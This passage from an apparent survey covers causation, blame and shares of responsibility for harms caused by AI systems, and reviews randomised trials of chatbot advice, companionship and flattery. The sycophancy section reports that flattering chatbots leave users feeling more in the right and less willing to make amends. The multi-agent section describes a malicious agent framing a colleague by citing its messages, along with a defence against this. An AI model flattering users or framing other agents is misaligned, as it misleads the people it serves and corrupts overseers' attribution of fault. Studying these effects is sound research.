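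Another approach is to look for the process that produced the harm. Hospital software may record which message the nurse opened before giving the dose, and that record would settle the question in the late case. Lewis once proposed a formal version of this approach. To decide whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we imagine the same throw with Billy absent. In that case, the bottle's breaking depends on her throw. Because her rock's flight is the same in both cases, we count her throw as a cause in the original case too.

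He gave this up partly because some causes work by removing an obstacle. If a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have stopped a bomber, the bombing depends on what the pilot did, but no chain of events has to connect his guns to the target. An AI system can do harm in the same way by silencing an alert that would have made a nurse check the dose, or by talking a user out of seeing a doctor. An investigator who looked only for a chain of events from the output to the injury could miss both.

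Carlson and colleagues think the underlying mistake is defining harm by counterfactuals. In their view, harming someone means negatively affecting their wellbeing, and they doubt that any purely counterfactual comparison captures this. This is plausible, but to apply it to Marta, we would still need a way to tell which answer affected her.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers have a test, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), for whether something caused a harm that would have happened anyway. The legal scholar Richard Wright set it out in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In the fuller version in Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without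 it.

We can apply it to the simultaneous recommendations by listing the ward assistant's answer, the nurse's rule, the supply of the drug and Marta's physical condition, and leaving out the pharmacy assistant's answer. The listed conditions were enough to kill her, but would not have been without the ward assistant's answer, so that answer was a cause. Swapping the two assistants' answers in the list shows that the pharmacy assistant's answer was a cause too.

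In the late case, only the ward assistant's answer passes. Wright gives the example of a fire that reaches a house after another fire has burned it down. The later fire didn't destroy the house, because it would have had to arrive while the house was still standing. Likewise, a set containing the pharmacy assistant's answer would have to include the nurse receiving it while Marta was alive, which never happened.

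The test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Suppose the nurse follows the majority of three assistants, and all three recommend the dangerous dose. No single vote was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary part of a sufficient pair. Wright uses *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which 26 mill owners each released a trivial amount of sewage into a creek and together made a landowner's property useless. The court held that the owners had caused the injury together, though none had caused it alone.

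Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that tests based on sets of causes could count a defendant's conduct as a cause when it was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. That is true, but each mill owner's conduct fits this description, and a test that excluded them all would leave the stench without a cause. The objection is stronger when contributions are tiny. Wright counts a contribution "no matter how minimal", so if a thousand assistants had voted, each vote would be a cause, and the test wouldn't measure how much any of them mattered.

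Philosophers also worry that the test would wrongly count a falling barometer as a cause of a storm, because it can belong to a set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, guarantees one. Wright credits Fumerton and Kress, in *Causation and the Law*, with showing him that he had to be more explicit about what "sufficient" means. He requires the conditions to complete a causal generalisation that runs from causes to effects. This excludes the barometer, but we then need to know a good deal about what causes what before we can use the test. We usually know enough in a hospital, but if a user becomes depressed after months of conversations with a chatbot, we may have no generalisation to apply.

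Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do when they learn of it. AI researchers have used related ideas. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2021) requires a cause to pass the test in the actual scenario and fail it in at least one counterfactual scenario. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, explain a simulated self-driving car's crash by finding a smallest set of obstacles that still reproduces it when the others are removed. The Halpern-Pearl definition, which the next section covers, instead tests for a difference in outcome while holding some of the actual facts fixed.

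### Two defences

Even if the ward assistant's company accepts that its product helped cause Marta's death, it could argue that an undetected bleed would have killed her at noon anyway. Or it could argue that the pharmacy assistant would have given the same answer. In both cases the company would be claiming that its product's answer made no difference, but the two arguments should be treated differently.

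For compensation, the important question is whether the other cause was wrongful. On Wright's account of tort law, a defendant who caused an injury escapes liability if it would almost certainly have happened without wrongdoing by anyone. In *City of Piqua v. Morris*, a city had neglected the drainage of an embankment, but the worst storm in the state's history would have flooded the plaintiff's land even if the city had done its job. The city didn't have to pay. The bleed could excuse the ward assistant's company in the same way, provided the company proved it. A mere probability wouldn't be enough. (A later section looks at how defendants use a victim's earlier risk factors.)

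A wrongdoer is not excused because another wrongdoer would have caused the same harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a fire that the railway had negligently started merged with a fire of unknown origin, and the two destroyed the plaintiff's property. The court said that the railway could escape liability by proving that the other fire had a natural origin, but that excusing it without that proof would "make a wrongdoer a favorite of the law". If the two assistants' companies could each escape liability by blaming the other, Marta's family would get nothing because two companies had wronged her instead of one.

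Wright's discussion of insurance suggests a further reason. A negligently built dam bursts and destroys a house that a lightning fire was about to burn down. If the homeowner had no fire insurance, the flood left him no worse off. If he had insurance, the flood cost him the payout, so the dam's owner is liable. By the same reasoning, if the pharmacy assistant's answer alone had killed Marta, her family could have sued that assistant's company. In the late case, her family lost that claim because of the ward assistant's answer.

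The defense that someone else would have said the same thing can still succeed if that person would have been blameless. Suppose a careful pharmacist, relying on a misprinted label, would almost certainly have given Marta the same dose. She would then have died without anyone doing wrong, as with the bleed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a case where the alternative is also wrongful, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The rebels' plan doesn't make the bombing harmless, and it would be strange if it excused whoever sent the drone.

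Blame depends more on what the company could have known when the assistant answered. A bleed that doctors discover only at the autopsy doesn't make the recommendation less reckless. If everyone had known that Marta was dying, a high dose for comfort might have been reasonable. The pharmacy assistant's mistake doesn't reduce the blame in either case, since recommending a dangerous dose is just as careless when another product recommends it too.

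Both arguments matter when choosing an answer, because an answer can only improve outcomes it can still change. If the bleed is going to kill Marta whatever the nurse gives her, the dose should depend on her comfort. If other sources would give the same bad advice, refusing to give it prevents less harm. If 1,000 users ask for advice that would injure them, and 90% of those refused would get it elsewhere and follow it, refusing them all still spares 100 people. Assessments of marginal risk apply the same discount to whole models.

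Even a figure of 100% would be no reason to give the dangerous advice. It would mean only that refusing, by itself, achieved nothing, and refusing is rarely the only alternative. The nurse would have followed the pharmacy assistant if the ward assistant had said nothing about the dose, but a warning that the dose was dangerous might have led her to check before giving it.

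## Formal definitions of actual cause and shares of responsibility

Imagining that the ward assistant never gave its answer, while keeping some other facts as they were, helps show what the answer did to Marta. If the pharmacy assistant's message reached the nurse only after Marta's death, for example, it seems fair to keep that message harmless in the imagined case too. But if we could keep or change any fact we liked, we could make almost anything look like a cause. In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed rules for which facts may be kept or changed, as part of a definition of actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. They revised the definition in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

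### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The definition applies within a structural causal model, with the background factors set to whatever they were on the occasion. In the 2015 version, an event or group of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we freeze them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
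3. No smaller part of the event meets conditions 1 and 2.

Halpern writes condition 2 as [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. X is the candidate cause and x′ is its changed value. W is the set of frozen variables and w is their actual values. ¬φ means that the outcome φ does not occur. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

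We can apply the definition to an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle, and Suzy's rock is slightly ahead. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| | What happened | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's miss frozen | Billy doesn't throw |
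|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy throws | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suzy's rock hits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy's rock hits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle breaks | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. No fact we could hold fixed would make the outcome depend on Billy's throw, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does. The same steps work for Marta when the pharmacy assistant's message comes too late. We hold fixed the fact that the nurse never gave her a dose on that assistant's advice, and the ward assistant's answer is then the cause.

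When the two answers arrive together, there is no such fact to hold fixed. Marta lives only if we change both answers, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each answer "part of a cause". If the two recommended drugs kill only in combination, however, changing either recommendation would have saved her, so each recommendation is a cause by itself.

The older versions let us set other variables to values they never had. If we supposed that the pharmacy assistant had recommended the usual dose, the ward assistant's answer would be a full cause even in the simultaneous case. That freedom led to the counterexample. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't fire, and a third man uses his own gun to shoot a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because we could suppose that the second man had fired and the third had not. The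 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition. Halpern proved that it is strictly more demanding, in that any part of a cause under it is also a cause under both older versions.

### Harm as falling below a default

An act can cause an outcome without harming anyone, so Beckers and colleagues add a default level of wellbeing to their definition of harm. On their account, an act harms a person if the outcome leaves the person below the default and the act, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They use "caused" in Halpern's sense, which allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. The harm is strict if the alternative, with no facts held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome.

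Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its lane and steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob, its driver. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. If no injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default is 1, Bob ends up below the default. If we hold fixed that his car did not hit the stationary one, and suppose that it had not hit the fence either, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have given him a score of 0.

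Bob disagrees. He thinks the car should have alerted him, and that he would have found a way round. If we add "alert Bob" to the model as a third option, and if he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Bob and the manufacturer now disagree about whether the car could have alerted him and what would have happened if it had.

Richens and colleagues, whose formula an earlier section applied to Ruth, use a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing. With "do nothing" as the default, steering into the fence was only a benefit to Bob, of 0.5. Their basic formula also relies on but-for comparisons, so it gives zero harm in both versions of Marta's case. For cases of preemption they offer a variant that counts an act's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths, so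 an analyst could pick whichever paths give the desired answer.

Richens and colleagues reply with counterexamples. In one, an officer is deciding whether to rescue a soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't try, and the soldier dies, as he would have anyway. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and suppose that the officer had attempted the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's decision was an actual cause of the death. The default has to be better than death, or else shooting the soldier would not count as harm, so it follows that the officer harmed him. The harm even counts as strict, since the soldier would have fared no worse if the officer had tried.

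This is a serious problem for the definition, because the officer could have done nothing to save the man. Another of their examples is less damaging. A thief takes some money from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for Bob gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had to begin with, he ends up no worse off, so the theft counts as harmless. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues also gives zero harm, because without the theft there would have been no gift. They recover the full loss by ignoring the path through the gift, but this requires the choice of path that Beckers and colleagues complained about.

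### Degrees of responsibility

Being part of a cause is all or nothing, yet a voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close election. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each majority voter has a degree of 1. When the answers from Marta's two assistants arrive together, each assistant has a degree of 1/2.

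The degree of responsibility assumes that we know everything about the case. Degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible beforehand. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care less about what a doctor believed than about what the doctor should have known. The same formula works with the beliefs the doctor should have had.

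Degree of blame can also be calculated from beliefs formed after the event. In the first model of Ruth's chest pain, there is a one-in-three chance that urgent care would have spared her, so the advice to rest has a degree of blame of 1/3.

The number is a limited measure of what people ordinarily mean by blame. Suppose the ward assistant's company thought there was a one in ten chance that the pharmacy assistant would make the same mistake. The company's degree of blame is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.95. If it had been certain of the other mistake, its degree of blame would be 0.5, and it is hard to see why knowing that another product is dangerous should halve a company's blame for selling a dangerous product of its own. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) points out that neither measure accounts for intentions, how bad the outcome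 was, or what else the agent could have done.

### Dividing a harm into shares

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to anything in particular. They total 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. Someone who has to divide a bill needs shares that add up to the whole, and the usual tool is the Shapley value, from game theory. We imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each one adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For contributor i out of n, the share is

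φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every group S that leaves out i.

Here v(S) is the amount of harm when only the members of S contribute, and |S| is the number of members. The shares add up to the total effect (efficiency). Contributors who add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry), and one who never adds anything gets zero (the null player property). If two harms are counted together, each contributor's share of the combined harm is the sum of its shares of the separate harms (additivity). No other way of dividing the harm has all four properties.

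Suppose a chatbot in a group chat makes up a story that Irene's restaurant poisoned its customers. Two members of the chat, Tom and Vera, each post the story on the town forum, and either post would have been enough to empty the restaurant. The harm requires the chatbot's output and at least one of the posts. The orders below are only a method of calculation, since Tom could not have posted the story before the chatbot invented it.

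| Order of joining | Who completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, Tom, Vera | Tom |
| Chatbot, Vera, Tom | Vera |
| Tom, chatbot, Vera | Chatbot |
| Vera, chatbot, Tom | Chatbot |
| Tom, Vera, chatbot | Chatbot |
| Vera, Tom, chatbot | Chatbot |

The chatbot completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, and Tom and Vera get 1/6 each. The chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1, because the harm disappears without its output. Tom and Vera each have a degree of 1/2, because each one's post makes a difference only if the other's is removed.

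| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Tom, Vera | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Two contributors, both needed | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two contributors, either enough | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Each majority voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each voter, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

With two contributors, the Shapley value is the same whether both were needed or either was enough. An insurer may accept that, but an engineer would want to know which was the case. Fixing one assistant would have saved Marta if she died from two drugs that were lethal only together, but not if both assistants recommended the same lethal dose. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause the failure without any other fault. However, the degree is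 1 both for the only voter in a 1–0 election and for each voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election, while the Shapley value falls from 1 to 1/100.

The Shapley value also needs a default output for every contributor, because v(S) depends on what the contributors outside S do instead. If the chatbot's default is to say nothing, its share is 2/3. If its default is the answer of a rival model that would have invented the same story, its share is zero, and Tom and Vera get half each. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, computes v(S) with only the agents in S active, so the analyst must decide what an inactive agent does.

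### Chance and many agents

In Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents outside the group do whatever makes the harm least likely. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash is therefore 1 as things went, 0.6 if only car 2 had braked, 0.2 if only car 1 had, and 0.12 if both had. The shares are

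- car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which was the risk even with perfect driving. Mu and Najib prove that their shares keep the properties listed above. They also show that checking statements about the shares, and finding stable strategies for agents that care about their own share, takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the running time may still be very long.

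Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If it had been as likely to slide as car 2, its share would have dropped from 0.64 to 0.32. Its owner could therefore halve the car's share by fitting worse tyres. The formula works as intended here, since it measures responsibility for the decision not to brake, given the tyres. To hold anyone responsible for the tyres, we would have to include the tyres in the model.

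Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply Halpern's definition to signed records of the commands that AI agents send each other, and check each verdict by replaying the run, a method discussed in a later section. They first discard commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which handles late preemption. Then they grade the remaining commands by degree of responsibility. They also count a required command that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, as a possible cause. In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, their method had about a third of the error of the standard approach, in which a model reads the log and judges who was at fault.

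They also describe an attack that no definition of causation could prevent. A malicious agent issues a harmful command if and only if a certain colleague has sent a message, and it cites that message when it does so. The colleague's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that the system had registered. They prove that this requirement makes it impossible to frame an agent that keeps to its duties, provided that the replays are exact, the record includes every influence between agents, and nobody has stolen a signing key.

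Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a simpler method. They measure each party's contribution by how much the probability of harm would fall without its decisions, count only harms it could have foreseen, and assign the remaining responsibility to institutions such as regulators. This is the but-for test with probabilities, and it has the same weakness. Tom and Vera would each be assigned no responsibility for what they did to Irene. In Marta's case, all the responsibility would go to the institutions instead of the two companies.

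### How much computing it takes

To check condition 2, we may have to try every set of variables that we could freeze, which is about a billion sets for a log of 30 messages. Halpern proved that deciding whether something is an actual cause is easier under the 2015 version than under the older ones, but still at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Exact Shapley values are no easier to compute in general, because the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. *MACIE* estimates them from a random sample of groups.

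Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since models of real disputes should have few variables. Richens and colleagues answer that even their small model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody can enumerate. Du and Chen search exhaustively, but only among the commands that led to the incident. Elimelech and colleagues estimate degrees of responsibility by sampling and use the estimates to guide the search for an explanation of a simulated car's crash, though this search sometimes misses the best explanation.

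Halpern's definition requires that the outcome depend on the event when some set of facts is held fixed. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) instead score how often the outcome depends on the event, averaged over many possible sets, and estimate this score by sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause. In their tests, the method agreed with Halpern's definition on all ten standard checks and still worked on models too large for an exact search. But it needs a complete causal model, and the sampling can miss the dependence if only a few rare sets reveal it.

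### What counts as normal

Urbaniak and colleagues use the running example of a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects women outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and doesn't get it. A man with her score would have failed the check, and a woman with a better score would still have been rejected, so neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that she were a man, she gets the loan. Her sex is therefore an actual cause and her credit is not, which seems right. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining a model's decisions, divides the responsibility about equally between them.

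This case has the same structure as the officer and the sharpshooters. The bank would have rejected Alice by one route or another, just as one sharpshooter or the other would have killed the soldier. In both cases, we find a cause if we hold fixed the fact that the second route was not used. A definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the cases alike, yet most people would probably say that Alice's sex caused her rejection but that the officer's decision did not cause the soldier's death.

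Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that there must be more to causation than the equations, and added a ranking of how normal situations are. In the version he later developed with Christopher Hitchcock, we can ignore an imagined situation if it is not at least as normal as what happened. This works well for a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. By the equations alone, the antidote caused the victim to survive. But to show this, we have to imagine the assassin adding poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story, so we can ignore it.

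Normality less clearly separates Alice's case from the soldier's. A sharpshooter who holds fire during the rescue would break his plan, but a bank that lends to a man with bad credit would also break its policy. If we rule out both situations, Alice's sex no longer counts as a cause. To keep only the bank's situation, we need some other reason for the ranking, perhaps that the bank's policy was unjust, and the definition of cause would then depend on a moral judgment. A later section covers how far people's own causal judgments depend on moral ones.

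### Choosing the variables

Verdicts also depend on which values a variable can take. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses voters who control blocks of votes. If one person has 1,000 votes and must cast them all the same way, a second person with a single vote never makes a difference and has a degree of responsibility of 0. If the first person may split the block, the single vote could break a tie, so the second person's degree of responsibility rises to 1/2, even if the first person doesn't split the block.

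The choice of variables can matter still more. Suppose that, in the case where Marta's two answers arrive together, the pharmacy company's expert adds a variable for "only the pharmacy assistant recommended the dangerous dose". In this model, Marta dies if the ward assistant recommends the dose or if the new variable is true. The model predicts the same result as the original for every combination of answers. But the new variable was false on the day. If we freeze it as false and change the ward assistant's answer, Marta lives. The ward assistant's answer is now a cause by itself, and the pharmacy assistant's answer is not part of any cause. The other company's expert can reverse the verdict by instead adding a variable for "only the ward assistant recommended the dangerous dose".

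Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure and considers the result a feature, because adding a variable shows that we care about how the outcome came about. That is reasonable when one person is asking the question, but in a dispute each side has a reason to care about a different mechanism. Beckers and colleagues reply that an explicit model at least shows people what they disagree about, and here the whole argument is about one added variable. There is also a reason to reject the expert's variable, since it only combines two answers that were already in the model, whereas "Billy's rock hits the bottle" describes an event that a camera could record. Requiring every variable to describe an event of its own would rule out both experts' variables and leave the two answers as joint causes of Marta's death.

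## Randomised experiments on the effects of AI responses

Formal definitions of cause and blame start from equations that specify what would have happened if the AI had answered differently. For real users, the best evidence about this comes from randomised trials, which give only averages over groups. The meaning of these averages depends on what the researchers randomised.

| What researchers randomise | Example | Question it answers |
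|---|---|---|
| Access to an AI | Some students get a chatbot and the rest don't | Are people better off having it? |
| The model | Some users get the new version, others the old one | Is the new version an improvement? |
| Its instructions | The same model flatters some users and stays neutral with others | How should the chatbot behave? |
| A single reply | Everyone describes the same problem and reads one of two replies | What does this reply do to people? |

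Withholding a chatbot from a random group shows how people fare with whatever they would otherwise have used, but not which of the chatbot's messages caused any difference. Randomising a single reply can isolate its effect, but the conversations diverge as soon as people answer it. Many academic trials randomise the chatbot's instructions, since a prompt is easy to change.

### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

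*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run in July 2025 by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers divided these participants into eight groups, one for each combination of three choices: whether the chatbot's prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for specific and actionable advice, and whether the chatbot could see the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

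In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Without that comparison, the first figure could make one short conversation with a chatbot seem to have more influence on what people do than it has. The difference of 16 percentage points is still large, though it compares different kinds of advice, and trying a new board game may be easier than changing jobs. This may not matter much, because people in the trial followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Of the three choices in the instructions, only access to personal details clearly affected the share of people who followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

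Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the trial found no lasting difference. The abstract describes the early result as advice having "temporarily reduced well-being", with the hobby group as the baseline. The discussion describes both kinds of conversation as giving a temporary boost, because the baseline there is how people felt before they started.

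The hobby group is also needed to interpret two other results. By the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but the same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, so it is little evidence that the advice was good. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice is about. Roughly 6–8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety that crossed a clinical threshold, or got clearly worse on the same scales. The rate was about the same in all nine groups, so it is not evidence that AI advice damages mental health.

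Everyone in the trial, including the hobby group, talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, or better than an evening with a friend. The claim in the paper's title that AI advice "does not improve their well-being" is relative to talking to an AI about hobbies.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. The second group's chatbot received a profile based on a survey the participant had filled in beforehand, and the third group's had no personal information.

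People's ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at nearly the same rate. These ratings rose about as fast in the group whose chatbot remembered nothing. A developer who had tested only the chatbot with memory could easily have credited the memory with increases that also occurred without it.

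Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, because all three groups had the same number of sessions. The analysis also excluded the roughly one in ten people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot least. Adding a group that first used the chatbot on day five would have helped to separate the effect of exposure from other influences, such as answering the same questionnaire five times.

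Personalisation did make some difference. After the study, people in the survey group were 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert for advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information. The survey group's comfort had stayed level while comfort in the other two groups had fallen, so the gap does not reflect an increase in people's comfort with seeking human help.

The trial also shows how hard it is to randomise exactly one thing. On the first day the memory chatbot had no memories to draw on, but its users were already less inclined to take its advice than users of the chatbot without personal information (effect size 0.35). (Effect sizes here are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the instructions on how to personalise,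 which both personalised chatbots had from the start. The "memory" group therefore received both memories and extra instructions, and the trial can't fully separate their effects.

### What the control group does instead

Before-and-after comparisons can miss a real benefit as well as suggest a false one. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly gave some of 486 students at three US colleges access to Flourish, a well-being app built around a chatbot. The others had only the support their colleges already offered. Over six weeks of term, mindfulness scores stayed level among students with the app but fell among those without it, so a before-and-after comparison of app users alone would have suggested no effect. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33),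 while depression, anxiety and stress showed no significant change.

However, students in the control group knew they hadn't received anything, so some of the benefit could come from getting attention or from wanting to please the researchers. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

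Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the control group something to do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act as a caring friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood more than the journal did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness.

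Sam's effect on loneliness is thus roughly zero compared with a journal, and it looks worse if the user would otherwise have spent the time texting a classmate. Which comparison matters depends on the user. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated older adults. The journal is the closer comparison for someone who has nobody to text.

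In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games as the comparison, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but this is weak evidence of no effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages would miss a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations nearly three times in four. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but the researchers hadn't randomised how humanlike it seemed, so a third factor could explain both.

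Another option is to use each person as their own control. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three exercise-coaching chatbots that differed only in how much empathy they showed, and had 13 people use them over six weeks. Step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions, although participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful. This design assumes that the first treatment has no lasting effect, as in Holland's light switch example. Successful coaching does have a lasting effect, because someone who gets into the habit of walking to work may still be walking when they start using the next chatbot. The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions.

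### Flattery compared with what?

A neutral control is hard to find in studies of how a chatbot should respond to someone who may have behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. One version affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version considered themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving version, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

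In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each then read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The effects were larger here. In the two experiments, people who read an affirming reply felt 2.07 and 1.55 points more in the right than those who read a critical one, and were 1.34 and 1.04 points less willing to make amends. People may be easier to sway about an imaginary quarrel than about their own. Telling some participants in one of the experiments that a person had written the reply made them trust it more, but did not significantly change its effect on their judgment.

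The gap of 1.03 points could mean that the flattering chatbot made people more self-righteous, that the disapproving one made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without any chatbot might have helped separate the two effects.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or leave them less able to see the other side, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict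 Cheng and colleagues, but it fits the possibility that disapproval explains part of their result.

Flattery did make a difference over a longer period. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattery group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. This is a reason to build less flattering chatbots, but it isn't evidence that chatbot users are less satisfied than non-users, because both groups used a chatbot.

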